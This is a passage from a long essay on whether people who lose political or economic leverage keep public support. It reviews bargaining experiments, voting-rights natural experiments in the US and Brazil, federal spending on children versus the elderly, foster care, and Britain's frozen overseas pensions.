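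The result matters for the dependence thesis because it suggests that concern for others may itself depend on how much leverage they have. The worked example in the previous section treated a ruler's personal concern for someone, *h*, as fixed. If rulers resemble these allocators, *h* may rise once that person has no leverage left. People who are gradually losing their leverage would then do worst shortly before they lose the last of it. For example, a union that can still call only a weak strike might provoke an employer without frightening him.

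There is also evidence against a rise. According to Wikipedia's article *Ultimatum game*, the share of selfish outcomes went from 30 per cent to nearly 100 per cent when Bolton and Zwick (1995) took away recipients' ability to punish allocators. Recipients could still refuse, but they gave up only their own share by doing so. Perhaps even a useless right of refusal is enough to keep the allocator thinking of the recipient as an opponent. If that guess is right, the extra generosity depends on how the rules of the game happen to describe the powerless person.

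In *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games*, Shor (2009) let allocators choose whether the recipient could refuse their offer. Most gave the recipient this veto, even though an allocator can carry out any division of the money, generous or mean, more reliably without it. Those who kept full control still offered more than allocators in ordinary dictator games do. Theories in which elites share power only under threat or for profit don't explain these results, although giving up control over a few dollars is very different from extending the vote.

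People also seem to repay somebody who has already given them something. *Deterrence-based trust in bargaining* (Van Dijk, Makagonova and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which the first player can either divide 20 chips or hand the decision to a second player, who has 60 chips to divide. The researchers varied how much the first player could hurt the second by refusing the division. First players cared a great deal about having that power. Second players hardly reacted to it and generally treated their partners well regardless. Such fairness could protect people who contributed when they were able to and have since lost their leverage, but it would not help those who never had anything to contribute.

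### Recipients who have to act together

A citizen can rarely veto anything alone. Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, designed a game in which recipients have to act together against an allocator. They put 256 students at a Finnish university into groups of four, each with one allocator and three recipients. The groups stayed together for 20 rounds. Each round, the allocator divided 100 points. The rules guaranteed each recipient at least 10, so the allocator could keep up to 70. An equal split would have given everyone 25.

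From the third round on, recipients in most groups could try to take away the allocator's points. Each could pay up to 10 of her own points into a common pot, and a fuller pot raised the chance of success, up to 95 per cent. Recipients kept their own shares whether or not the attempt succeeded, but never got back what they had paid in. In the easy condition, one person's contribution could be enough. In the hard condition, the recipients had little chance unless all three paid in nearly everything they could. In a fourth set of groups, recipients had no way to take away the allocator's points.

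| Rejection was | Groups | Points each recipient received per round | Points each recipient earned per round, after paying into the pot | Points the allocator earned per round | Successful rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 16 | 17.1 | 16.6 | 50.1 | None |
| Hard | 16 | 17.5 | 14.8 | 48.0 | 5 |
| Medium | 12 | 20.9 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 51 |
| Easy | 20 | 21.9 | 19.9 | 22.5 | 120 |

The earnings cover all 20 rounds. In the first, the computer gave every recipient 10, so the earnings are slightly lower even where nobody could pay into a pot.

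The threat of rejection was clearly enough to raise offers. In the second round, before anyone had heard about rejection, the four sets of allocators did not differ significantly. In the third, as soon as the researchers explained the rules, allocators in the easy condition offered the three recipients a total of 67 points, compared with 49 where rejection was impossible. They had not yet had an offer rejected, and later rejections did not change their behaviour much.

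But most of what recipients got did not depend on the threat. Of the 22 points each received in the easy condition, the rules guaranteed 10. Allocators who had nothing to fear gave about 7 more, and fear of rejection can account for only the remaining 5. In this game, a guaranteed minimum gave recipients more points than the power to resist did. This is relevant to comparing legal rights with votes or strikes, although Gordon and Puurtinen enforced their minimum, and outside an experiment somebody has to enforce it.

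The rise that Handgraaf and colleagues found did not appear here. Powerless recipients received slightly less than those who could mount only a difficult rejection (17.1 against 17.5), but the difference is far too small to mean anything. The guaranteed 10 points may have stopped allocators from feeling responsible for the recipients' fate. Group size may also have mattered, since allocators faced three people instead of one. Allocators without much to fear kept about half the points, as if they were splitting with a single partner, and left the three others to share the rest. Gordon and Puurtinen cite other research that found people more selfish towards larger groups. If the same is true of governments, pensioners and disabled people would be at a disadvantage, because governments deal with them in millions.

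The hard condition also differs from slight power in the earlier game. A recipient whose refusal destroys a tenth of the money can never do much damage, whereas three determined recipients in the hard condition could take away everything the allocator had kept. With 16 groups in each of the two conditions and a lot of variation between groups, the experiment could also easily have missed a real rise of three points per recipient. Gordon and Puurtinen asked players whether they felt it was their role to ensure fairness, but left the impossible condition out of that comparison because they hadn't asked its recipients. Their results therefore don't directly test the responsibility explanation.

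Still, recipients with a little power did end up worse off than those with none, for a different reason. Recipients in the hard condition spent so much on resistance, almost all of it wasted, that they finished with 14.8 points a round, while the powerless finished with 16.6. Over time they also became more willing to put up with poor offers. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a review of research on how recipients decide, similarly reports that people who see their position as weak accept more unfair offers. People who are losing leverage may therefore stop using it before it is gone.

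Allocators in the easy condition were also more inclined than those in the hard condition to see ensuring a fair outcome as their job. So leverage can strengthen a norm among the people it restrains, and a norm that appears independent of leverage may weaken when the leverage is removed. Handgraaf and colleagues found that allocators felt more responsible as recipients' power disappeared, while Gordon and Puurtinen found that they felt more responsible as recipients' power increased. Both can be true if responsibility is strong when recipients have either no power or a lot of it and weak in between, but nobody has shown that in a single experiment.

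All these recipients had to rely on themselves or on people in the same position. Güth and van Damme (1998) came closer to testing indirect leverage. In their game, an allocator divided money among himself, a recipient who could veto the whole division, and a third player who had no say. Allocators were generous to the recipient with the veto, mainly because they feared a veto. Recipients used the veto when their own share was too small, but not to defend the third player. The players were strangers with no particular reason to care about each other, and a sister of the third player might use the veto very differently. But the experiment gives little reason to expect that sympathetic strangers will use their own leverage to help people who have none.

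### Emails to American legislators

Experiments on students can't show how politicians behave, so Broockman (2013), in *Black Politicians Are More Intrinsically Motivated To Advance Blacks’ Interests*, experimented on politicians. In November 2010 he emailed all 6,928 state legislators in the United States under the name Tyrone Washington, which nearly always belongs to a black man. The email said that Tyrone had lost his job and asked how to get unemployment benefits. A random half of the legislators read that he lived in their own district, and the other half read that he lived in a distant city in the same state.

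The idea came from a black legislator whom Broockman had interviewed. When asked to prove that he cared about black people and didn't just want their votes, the legislator said that he answered letters from black people outside his district and that his white colleagues didn't.

After excluding bounced emails and some other unusable cases, Broockman had 5,593 legislators, 364 of them black. The legislators answered 55.5 per cent of the emails from inside their districts and 28.9 per cent of those from outside. Most of the answers were helpful. The chance of a reply fell by nearly half when the sender could not vote for or against the legislator, but more than a quarter of the legislators still helped a poor stranger who could do very little for them.

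The fall in replies probably overstates the effect of votes. American legislators are supposed to look after their own districts, and one who ignored an email from Houston may have assumed that somebody there would deal with it. A few copied their replies to the legislator who represented the city. This division of labour would leave nobody without help as long as everyone has a representative. Children in state care and non-citizens also live in somebody's district, but they have no vote there. An email from a person who plainly could not vote anywhere would much better separate the effect of votes from that of the division of labour.

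The size of the fall differed by legislators' race. Among those who weren't black, the response rate dropped from 56 per cent inside the district to 29 per cent outside it, while among black legislators it dropped from 46 to 32 per cent. Broockman reasons that legislators answer partly for an electoral reward and partly for personal satisfaction, and that distance reduces only the first. Since distance mattered more to the legislators who weren't black, he infers that the electoral reward is a larger part of their motive. If black legislators are also at least as keen overall to help black people, which a lot of earlier research supports, then personal satisfaction must be a larger part of theirs.

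The raw figures cast doubt on that last assumption, because black legislators answered fewer of the emails from inside their districts. But they also tend to represent poorer districts, so Broockman compared them with colleagues of the same party from districts with similar incomes and similar numbers of black residents. In this more convincing comparison of 717 legislators, both groups answered emails from their own districts at similar rates, and the drop in response rate for emails from outside the district was 18.5 percentage points larger among those who weren't black.

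Broockman found the same pattern when the sender lived more than 200 miles away, and in states where black Democrats had little prospect of winning a statewide election. These results make it less likely that black legislators helped because they hoped to run for statewide office or because black political networks might hear about a snub. The pattern also held where legislators had no staff to answer their emails. Broockman could not compare Tyrone with a white sender, because there were too few black legislators to divide into four groups, so it is possible that black legislators are readier to help anyone who is out of work. He points out, though, that Democrats in general were no more responsive to the distant sender than Republicans were.

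Like the worked example, Broockman's formula combines a reward that shrinks as voters matter less with a personal concern that doesn't shrink. His results suggest that both are real, and that the personal concern is stronger when the legislator and the sender belong to the same group. If politicians no longer needed votes, the people who kept some protection might be those who resembled the politicians. Black Americans can elect black legislators while they have the vote, but people with severe intellectual disabilities will hardly ever have one of their own in office, and would depend on politicians who have a disabled child or brother.

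### From students to institutions

These results can't be applied directly to governments, because being decent in these experiments took little money or effort. Lifelong care for one disabled person can cost more than all the experiments put together. The 100 chips in van Dijk's Leiden experiment were worth 10 guilders, about $4 at the time, and the researchers eventually paid every student the same amount. The Finnish students earned about €14 on average. A typical helpful email to Tyrone was around 50 words long.

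Students are not typical either. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, an economics textbook chapter, reports that Kenyan farmers were much less willing than American students to accept low offers. In Papua New Guinea, recipients commonly refused offers of more than half, some because a large gift creates a debt that is hard to repay. Allocators among the Machiguenga of Peru tend to offer less than students do. What people feel they owe a stranger depends partly on where they grew up, which fits an explanation based on norms better than one based on human nature. Survey experiments on welfare include a wider range of people, but the participants give up no money of their own. Researchers have also had language models play these games, but the results are better evidence about the models than about governments.

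A more serious difference is that the researchers picked their allocators at random, whereas politicians and executives compete for their positions, and the winners may not be the generous ones. In *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members’ Decision-Making Behavior*, participants could gain the allocator's role by reporting false numbers. Those who had lied to get it gave less than others when the recipient had no veto, but offered more when she had one, presumably to avoid a refusal. An institution run by such people would look considerate until the people it served lost their leverage. Of the 160 students whom van Dijk and colleagues could classify in Leiden, 71 were self-interested. If that type is more common among people who seek power, the averages from these experiments overestimate how generous real allocators are.

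Generous allocators also ran no risk of losing their position. Even a successful rejection in Gordon and Puurtinen's game left the allocator in charge for the next round, and no rival group could displace a group that shared too much. Duvenaud's long-run argument is about that kind of competition, between states that spend on people they don't need and states that don't. To test it in a laboratory, researchers would have to let the groups whose allocators kept the most grow at the expense of the others, then see how many allocators continued to share.

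## Children, votes and relatives who vote

Children cannot vote, but most have parents who can. If governments serve children because their parents vote, schools and clinics should improve when parents gain the vote and get worse when parents lose it. Researchers have tested this in the United States and Brazil, where voting rules changed at different times in different places.

### Mothers who gained the vote

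American women won the vote one state at a time. Wyoming let women vote in 1869, when it was still a territory. By 1920, when the Nineteenth Amendment extended the vote to women nationwide, 29 of the 48 states had already let them vote in at least some elections. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2008) tested whether health spending and child deaths changed abruptly once a state's women could vote.

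After US states gave women the vote, child deaths fell by 8 to 15 per cent, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide. Local spending on public health rose by about 35 per cent, according to Almendron's *It's Susan B. Anthony Day. Here's how women's suffrage changed the world*. Much of the money paid for door-to-door campaigns that taught people to boil water and wash their hands. Deaths fell only from childhood infections that better hygiene helps to prevent. If these states had merely been getting richer, deaths from other causes would probably have fallen too.

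States that chose to let women vote might have been growing more concerned about children anyway. In an early draft of the study, Miller (2006) found no unusual change in child deaths just before the laws passed. The effect was also no different in states that had women's suffrage imposed on them by the Nineteenth Amendment, which is hard to explain if growing concern for children led to both suffrage and the spending.

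Most of these children already had a father who could vote, so having a relative with a vote was not enough. It also mattered what that relative wanted from the government. Miller's explanation is that women put more weight on children's welfare than men did.

Politicians reacted before they knew how women would vote. In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which gave the federal Children's Bureau over $1 million a year for the health of mothers and babies. Over seven years the programme held 183,252 health conferences and visited more than 3 million homes. Miller's draft quotes a historian who judged that Congress acted mainly out of fear of being punished at the polls. By 1929 it was clear that women did not vote as a bloc, and Congress let the programme lapse. Doctors had also lobbied hard against it, so the fading fear of women's votes may be only part of the reason.

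In American cities in 1900, one child in five died before the age of five, and by the late 1930s that risk had dropped by 65 per cent. Miller's draft attributes nearly 10 per cent of the national decline in child deaths between 1900 and 1930 to women's suffrage. Most of the decline had other causes, including clean water and sewers, which voters wanted for themselves, as they had in Britain.

*Who Benefited from Women's Suffrage?* (Kose, Kuka and Shenhav, 2018) found that children from poor families got considerably more schooling if they grew up after women had gained the vote. The gains were largest among black children and Southern whites. The gains for black children are surprising because most lived in the South, where poll taxes and literacy tests kept most of their mothers from voting. Perhaps white women's votes led to spending on services that also reached black children, or perhaps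 some white women wanted those services to reach them. Either way, many black children seem to have benefited from the votes of people outside their families.

### Black parents who lost the vote and regained it

After the Civil War, black men in the South voted in large numbers. In 1876, about three-quarters of those eligible voted in Louisiana and South Carolina. Republican governments, which relied on black voters, levied property taxes to pay for public schools. Between 1870 and 1910, eleven Southern states passed laws to keep black people from voting, including poll taxes that people had to pay before they could register.

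*Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu, 2012) compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders. These counties usually had similar soil, crops and racial attitudes, but one state might adopt a poll tax years before the other. Poll taxes and literacy tests each cut turnout by 8 to 22 per cent. The number of teachers per child fell by 10 to 23 per cent in black schools but did not change significantly in white schools, whereas a general shortage of money would have hurt both.

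So black schools kept at least three-quarters of the teachers they would otherwise have had. That doesn't show how much people would get with no votes at all, because each law removed only some voters and the counties across the border had their own ways of keeping black people from voting. Landowners also had a selfish reason not to close the schools, since black workers could move away. Some workers did, and the black population of the affected counties fell by 4 per cent.

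Southern farming depended on black workers' labour, but that did not protect them much, just as it had not protected enslaved people. Naidu estimates that losing the vote cost black workers the equivalent of at least 15 per cent of their annual income, while landowners gained 12 per cent.

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 reversed the change. It abolished literacy tests in seven of the eleven Southern states. Just before the act, fewer than 8 per cent of black adults in Mississippi were registered to vote. By 1967, more than half of black adults in every Southern state were registered, according to a 2012 National Bureau of Economic Research summary of *Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012). Cascio and Washington examined whether state governments then sent more money to counties with many black residents. Such counties might have gained for other reasons, such as new federal programmes,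 so the study compared them with similar counties in Southern states that had no literacy test to abolish.

When new voters raised a county's turnout by 10 per cent, its transfers from the state rose by roughly 10 per cent. Children were among the main beneficiaries, since states paid for a large part of local schooling. The white politicians who controlled these budgets had mostly opposed the act, so a sudden growth in sympathy is unlikely to explain the increase.

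### Brazilian parents whose votes began to count

Poor Brazilians already had the right to vote in the 1990s, but many of their votes didn't count. The paper ballot required people to write a candidate's name or number, and officials threw out large numbers of blank or badly completed ballots. Electronic voting machines showed a photograph of the candidate and guided voters through each step. Fujiwara estimated in a 2010 draft that the machines in effect gave the vote to 11 per cent of the electorate, mostly people with little education.

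In 1998 only the larger municipalities had voting machines, so Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, could compare places just above and just below the size cut-off. States set health spending, so for that he compared when different states changed their spending. As he expected, states where many people voted by machine in 1998 shifted their spending towards the poor soon afterwards, and the other states caught up after 2002, when everybody had machines.

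Health spending rose by about a third after Brazil introduced electronic voting, according to Oxfam's *How introducing electronic votes in Brazil saved lives and increased health spending* (2017). Less educated mothers made more prenatal visits and had fewer underweight babies, while neither changed for more educated mothers. *Free or fair elections?* points out that the voting machines also made it harder for officials to add false votes during the count, so some of the effect may have come from cleaner elections.

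| Change in voting | Effect on what children got | What they got without those votes |
|---|---|---|
| American women gain the vote, 1869–1920 (Miller) | Child deaths fall by 8–15% | Most of the fall in child deaths from 1900 to 1930 |
| Southern states pass poll taxes and literacy tests (Naidu) | Teachers per child in black schools fall by 10–23% | At least three-quarters of the teachers |
| The Voting Rights Act ends literacy tests (Cascio and Washington) | State money for a county rises about in line with turnout | Smaller transfers from the state |
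| Brazil introduces voting machines (Fujiwara) | Health spending rises by a third, and less educated mothers have fewer underweight babies | About three-quarters of the later health spending |

Kindness alone can't explain the last column, because in every case other adults with similar interests could still vote, and many services reached everybody. Studies of wider suffrage in Europe tend to find much smaller effects, if any. But four changes in two countries all moved spending in the direction the dependence thesis predicts, and it is hard to see how norms or elite altruism could have changed so suddenly on the same dates.

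### Children compared with the elderly

American children do worse than pensioners, which suggests that their parents' votes don't serve them as well as votes of their own would. The demographer Samuel Preston drew attention to this gap in 1984, in *Children and the Elderly*. In 1970, children were less likely to be poor than people over 65, but by 1982 they were roughly 50% more likely to be.

Preston argued that old people have three sets of supporters. Old people vote in their own interest, their grown-up children vote on their behalf, and younger workers vote for benefits that they expect to draw one day. No voter will be a child again, so children have only their parents and any other adults who care about them. Parents were also becoming a smaller share of the electorate as families shrank and people lived longer.

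Van Parijs (1998), in *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice*, cites a 1982 Belgian survey in which young people were much more likely to support higher pensions than old people were to support higher child benefits. Higher pensions had the support of 61 per cent of people under 25 and 80 per cent of those over 65. Higher child benefits had the support of 52 per cent of people aged 25 to 34, the group most likely to have small children, but only 31 per cent of those over 65.

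Children are nearly a quarter of the American population, according to KUNM's *New report finds federal investments in children are expected to continue declining* (2026), but they received only 8 per cent of federal spending in the 2024 fiscal year. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation gives the amount as $532 billion, plus $133 billion in tax reductions. The usual source for these figures is *Kids' Share*, the Urban Institute's regular report on public spending on children. The Urban Institute expects children's share of federal spending to fall to about 6 per cent by 2035, according to San Diego for Every Child's *Federal Budget Overlooks Children* (2026).

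Kearney and Pardue (2023) calculate that in 2019 the federal government spent $5.20 on each elderly person for every $1 it spent on each child. Temporary pandemic aid narrowed the ratio to 3.68 to 1 in 2021. Lesley's *Who Does the Federal Budget Actually Work For?* cites more recent figures from the Penn Wharton budget model of $43,700 in federal spending per retiree and $4,300 per person under 26. This ratio is higher, at about ten to one, partly because the younger group includes young adults, who draw few benefits.

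Federal figures exaggerate the difference, because states and local governments pay for most schooling. All levels of government together spent $32,146 per person over 65 and $14,389 per child in 2016, according to America (2019), a Catholic magazine. The Economic Policy Institute's *Kids vs. seniors* also objects that old people cost more because they are ill more often and American health care is so expensive. Children need less from the government because they normally live with adults who feed and house them.

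Even a ratio of about two to one is hard to explain if governments invest in people for a return. Children have decades of work and taxes ahead of them, and San Diego for Every Child cites an estimate that each dollar spent on programmes for them returns $7. Most pensioners will never work again. A ruler who cared only about returns would heavily favour children, so votes seem to matter more here than future usefulness. Many voters also think pensioners have earned their benefits by paying contributions all their working lives, which would widen the gap even if pensioners voted less.

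Parents are also badly organised. Van Parijs reports that the main American lobby for older people, AARP, had over 33 million members and 350,000 active volunteers in the 1990s. Households with children outnumbered households of retired people by nearly two to one, but had no lobby nearly as strong. Parents of small children have less spare time than pensioners, and their children soon grow up, whereas somebody who joins a pensioners' lobby at 65 may need it for another twenty years. At the 1992 American election, 70 per cent of people over 65 voted, compared with less than half of those in their early twenties.

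Parents' votes don't always prevent cuts, either. From 2017 until 2026, Britain's two-child limit withheld some benefits from third and later children, even when their parents could vote.

### Extra votes for parents

One remedy is to let parents vote on their children's behalf. Van Parijs traces the idea to Henri Lasserre, a French writer who proposed in 1873 that citizens of every age should have a vote, with the male head of each family casting all of his family's votes. In 1923 the French parliament agreed by 440 votes to 135 to consider a bill that combined votes for children with votes for women. The government stalled, an election and a financial crisis followed, and women did not get the vote until the 1940s. Van Parijs found the idea in use only in French-ruled Tunisia and Morocco between the wars, where a father of four or more children had a second vote.

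In the 1990s the idea's supporters included France's far-right National Front, a Social Democrat who was Berlin's justice minister, and an all-party children's commission in the German parliament, which asked the government to study it. The nationalists mostly wanted more births, while others wanted fairer treatment of families or voters who would think further ahead.

Proposals differ on who should cast the vote. Lasserre gave it to fathers. The sociologist Stein Ringen would give mothers one extra vote, because his research on family budgets suggests that they put children's interests first more often than fathers do. Another version gives each parent half a vote per child. Counting every child would have enlarged the American electorate by half in 1960 but by only a third in 2000, because there were fewer children per adult.

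Van Parijs is interested in the scheme because he wants institutions that lead to just policies even when voters are selfish. He takes several objections seriously. Parents of large families may be poorer on average and have more urgent worries, so giving them more votes could make politics more short-sighted. Parents might also use their extra votes to make childless people pay for a way of life that the childless didn't choose or couldn't have. And if the law treats a vote as a tool for defending one's own family, older voters may feel free to ignore everybody else's children. He answers this last objection by pointing to women's suffrage. Suffrage may have relieved husbands of a duty to vote with their wives in mind, but women gained far more from voting than they lost from men considering them less.

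The German sociologist Claus Offe raised a more basic difficulty. Parents can get extra votes only if a majority supports them, but a majority that cares that much about children could already vote for better schools. Van Parijs replies that today's majority may not last, so it makes sense to change the rules while it exists. People may also support the change for unrelated reasons, as the nationalists did. These are fair points, but they mean that children would first need the goodwill of people who don't depend on them. Extra votes could then protect children after that goodwill had faded.

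In terms of the earlier example, a proxy vote raises a child's *v* from 0 to 1, and a parent decides how to use it. The vote still has value only while the ruler needs votes, and it would do little for a child with no parent to cast it.

### Politicians with daughters and disabled relatives

Some relatives have more than a vote. A legislator with a deaf brother can write the law himself, and doesn't have to threaten anybody.

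The sex of a politician's children is close to a natural experiment, because it is largely decided by chance. In 2008 Ebonya Washington compared members of the US House of Representatives who had the same number of children but different numbers of daughters. Between 1997 and 2004, those with more daughters voted more liberally on women's issues, especially reproductive rights. The study became well known as evidence that family ties influence how politicians use their power.

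Later researchers could not find the effect at other times. Green, Hyman-Metzger and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting a Natural Experiment*, collected the data again and extended it to twenty Congresses, from 1981 to 2021. In the four that Washington had studied, each extra daughter raised a member's score by 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, on which the parties were 0.649 apart. Over all twenty, the effect was 0.019, small enough to be due to chance. They also found no effect before 1997, when the parties were less divided, which counts against an earlier group's suggestion that party loyalty had come to outweigh family feeling. They conclude that Washington happened to study an unusual set of legislators.

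This only slightly weakens the case for relatives in office. Nearly every politician without a daughter has a mother, a wife or female colleagues, so a daughter may teach him little. Women also make up half the electorate, so he has to consider their interests anyway. A severely disabled child probably changes a parent's life and views much more than a daughter does.

The history of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 suggests that people with little leverage can benefit when their relatives hold power. The act bans discrimination against disabled people and requires employers and businesses to make reasonable adjustments for them. Lowell Weicker, who introduced the first version in the Senate, had a son with Down's syndrome. Tom Harkin, who steered the final bill through the Senate, had a deaf brother and gave part of a speech in sign language so his brother could understand it.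 Edward Kennedy had a sister with an intellectual disability and a son who had lost a leg to cancer. Tony Coelho, the first sponsor in the House, had epilepsy himself.

This isn't a randomized comparison, and in a legislature of 535 people, many members who did nothing for the bill must have had disabled relatives too. The final version passed the Senate by 91 votes to 6, so most of its supporters can't have been moved by a disabled brother or son. Disabled people had also campaigned for years, and that March some of them left their wheelchairs and crawled up the steps of the Capitol. The act cost the federal government little, because private businesses paid for most of the ramps. Having a disabled relative more plausibly explains why a few senators gave the bill so much of their time than why it passed.

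Women in office may help children in a similar way. *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality* (Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues, 2020) followed 3,167 Brazilian municipalities from 2000 to 2015 and found that deaths of children under five fell after a town elected a female mayor, and when women's share of state and federal legislators rose to 20 per cent or more. A town that starts electing women may be changing in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than Fujiwara's.

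### Children in state care

About 330,000 American children are in foster care. Courts have taken most of them from their parents because of neglect or abuse. Roughly a third live with grandparents or other relatives, who may speak up for them, but the rest depend mainly on people paid to look after them. The children's parents are often poor, ill or in prison, and seldom have influence over officials.

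On paper these children have considerable rights. Federal law requires a written plan for each child and a review of the case at least every six months, and the federal government pays part of the cost. In one respect they have more protection than children who live with their parents. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that a Wisconsin county had not violated the constitutional rights of Joshua DeShaney, a four-year-old whose father beat him until he had permanent brain damage. Social workers had repeatedly noted signs of abuse, but the boy was living with his father, not in state custody. Lower courts have held that once a state takes a child into custody, it must keep the child reasonably safe. Some other rights don't depend on parents' votes either. American public schools, for instance, have to admit children whose families are in the country illegally.

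Governments can also spend very large sums on children in care. In England, where councils have a legal duty to promote these children's welfare, the National Audit Office reported in 2025 that a place in a children's home cost about £318,000 a year on average. Councils would not be expected to spend this much if money went only to people with leverage. But part of the price reflects the leverage of the companies that run the homes. Places are scarce and councils have to house the children, so they pay what the companies ask. In 2022 the competition regulator found that the largest providers were making profits of more than 20 per cent.

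Young people who have been in foster care often do poorly as adults. Mark Courtney and colleagues followed a group of them in three Midwestern states. At 26, fewer than half had a job, and 8 per cent had a college degree, compared with 46 per cent of people their age. Much of the damage was done before the state stepped in, so these figures don't measure how well it treated them. The economist Joseph Doyle found a better test in Illinois, where some investigators were quicker than others to remove children, and families were assigned to investigators mostly by chance. Among older children whom some investigators would have removed and others would not, those who stayed at home tended to have fewer teenage pregnancies and higher earnings, which suggests that they were better off with troubled families than in state care.

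Two American practices show more directly what a child loses without a relative to object. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, compared foster children with other children on Medicaid in five states. Doctors were prescribing psychiatric drugs to the foster children at 2.7 to 4.5 times the rate for the others. Foster children do have more mental health problems, but hundreds of them were taking five or more of these drugs at once, which no medical evidence supported.

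The other practice is keeping foster children's Social Security payments. A child whose working parent dies is usually entitled to these payments, which a surviving parent or grandparent would normally manage. In 2021 NPR and the Marshall Project reported that foster care agencies in at least 36 states were searching their files for eligible children, applying for the money on their behalf and keeping it to cover the cost of care. The Supreme Court had allowed agencies to keep the money this way in 2003. Many of the children never knew. Their parents had paid for this insurance, which should have protected them even from a selfish government, but nobody was left to collect it for them.

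Some of this has improved, although the children have gained no power. Several states, beginning with Maryland in 2018, have limited how much of the money their agencies may keep. Pressure for these limits came largely from law professors, journalists and people who had grown up in care. Children's Rights, an advocacy organisation, has sued many states over unsafe foster homes and often won court-supervised reforms. In 2008 Congress offered states money to keep supporting young people in care up to the age of 21. The bill passed both houses without a recorded vote against it, though few voters would have noticed if it had failed. The measure cost little by federal standards and states were free to decline, so it is stronger evidence that legislators will help these children at low cost than that they would make a real sacrifice.

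Congress has also recognised that rights protect a child less when no family member can insist on them. Under federal law every disabled child is entitled to a suitable education, and parents can challenge a school that doesn't provide it. If the child is a ward of the state and has no parent to do this, someone must be appointed as a "surrogate parent", who cannot work for an agency that educates or cares for the child. Many surrogates are volunteers, so a severely disabled child's education in state care may depend on whether a stranger nearby is willing to read school reports and argue with officials.

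## Pensions in democracies, autocracies and oil states

Pensioners can usually put pressure on governments themselves. In *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia*, Vlandas reviews research showing that older people in Europe are more likely than younger people to vote and to join a political party, and that older Americans also give more money to campaigns. Older voters punish governments that cut pensions or let prices rise, but they care less about unemployment and slow growth, which hardly affect a pension. As electorates have aged, governments have spent more on pensions and less on education and families.

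A pension is also a promise to people who are still at work. In most rich countries, this year's contributions pay for this year's pensions, and contributors get in return a claim on the future wages of people who may still be at school. Suppose a worker of 45 expects a pension of £12,000 a year for 20 years, or £240,000 in all. If the government halved the pensions of today's 80-year-olds, she might think there was a one-in-four chance that it would later halve hers. Her expected pension would then be worth £30,000 less, even though the government had not cut it. So she has a selfish reason to oppose the cut even if her own parents are dead. If the cut is made anyway, she also has a reason to avoid paying contributions.

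Britain's treatment of pensioners fits this pattern. Under the triple lock, the state pension has risen in most years since 2011 by the highest of average earnings growth, inflation or 2.5 per cent. The full new state pension is now £241.30 a week and, according to International Adviser's *UK state pension set to breach personal tax allowance* (2026), will probably rise to about £251 in April 2027. The government wants to replace the triple lock and spend the savings on a National Care Service. But according to Puri's *Millions of Pensioners Face State Pension Shake-up* (2026), the change would not come until April 2030, and pensions would still keep up with inflation. Ministers have reason to be cautious after an earlier retreat over winter fuel payments, and the next general election is due by August 2029.

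A better test of the dependence thesis needs pensioners who have no vote, or whose treatment workers are unlikely to notice.

### British pensioners abroad

Britain pays state pensions to 1.12 million people abroad, and over 40 per cent of them never get an annual rise, according to Hall's *Frozen Pensions*. *Frozen pensions for UK citizens overseas* (2024), a UK Parliament motion that 37 members signed, puts the number who never get one at 453,000. Most live in Australia, Canada, South Africa and New Zealand. Someone who retired to Australia in April 2016 on the full new pension still gets £155.65 a week and has lost almost £19,400, according to Financial Reporter's *Retiring abroad could cost pensioners £77,000 in frozen state pension income*. Interactive investor's *Retiring abroad?* shows that a pensioner who left in 2010 was getting £5,077 a year in 2025–26, when the same pension in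 Britain was worth £9,175.

Half of the frozen pensioners get £65 a week or less, according to the National Pensioners Convention, a campaign group. The freeze explains only part of this, since many people who emigrate have not worked in Britain long enough to earn a full pension. A fairer comparison is with other pensioners abroad. Actuarial Post's *Over 450k retirees living abroad have state pension frozen* reports that frozen pensioners get £2,300 a year less on average than those abroad who receive the annual rise.

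Britain increases the pensions it pays to people living in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and most countries with which it has a social security agreement, including the United States. A British pensioner on the American side of Niagara Falls gets the increase, but one on the Canadian side doesn't.

Voting rights cannot explain why Britain raises some pensions abroad and not others. Until January 2024, British citizens lost the vote after 15 years abroad. A pensioner who had lived in Spain for 20 years could not vote but got a rise every April, while one who had lived in Canada for two years could vote but got no increase. The pensioner in Spain benefited from an international agreement under which Spain owed similar duties to its own pensioners in Britain, which gave her indirect leverage through a foreign government. In the UK Parliament's *State Retirement Pensions* (2026), a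 minister says that Britain raises pensions abroad only where the law requires it, gives priority to pensioners living in the UK, and has no plans to change this.

Since January 2024, British citizens have been able to vote however long they have lived abroad. In a Commons debate in May 2025, published by Westminster Brief, one member said that many frozen pensioners had registered to vote again. The freeze has continued, but this is only weak evidence that votes don't matter, because overseas voters are spread across the constituencies where they used to live. Even if all 453,000 frozen pensioners were British citizens and registered, they would average only about 700 per constituency. The American women and black Southerners whose votes changed public spending were far more numerous. The campaign group End Frozen Pensions (2026) also complains that Parliament renews the freeze every year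 with no routine debate or vote, so members rarely have to defend it.

The promise to workers does little to protect these pensioners either, because few workers know that the government limits it in this way. The National Pensioners Convention reports that 85 per cent of frozen pensioners did not know about the freeze before they left Britain. Workers with no plans to emigrate probably haven't heard of it either.

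Even so, Britain keeps paying the frozen amount for decades, whatever the pensioner's nationality. A Brazilian nurse who worked in Britain for 15 years and then went home never had a vote in a British general election, and can no longer strike or withhold taxes, but she will get a pension. Stopping such payments would save money, and most British voters wouldn't notice. A legal right that courts enforce seems to protect her. Leverage may still play a small part, since Britain employs many foreign nurses and might find it harder to recruit them if it cancelled the pensions of those who had left.

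### Pensions without elections

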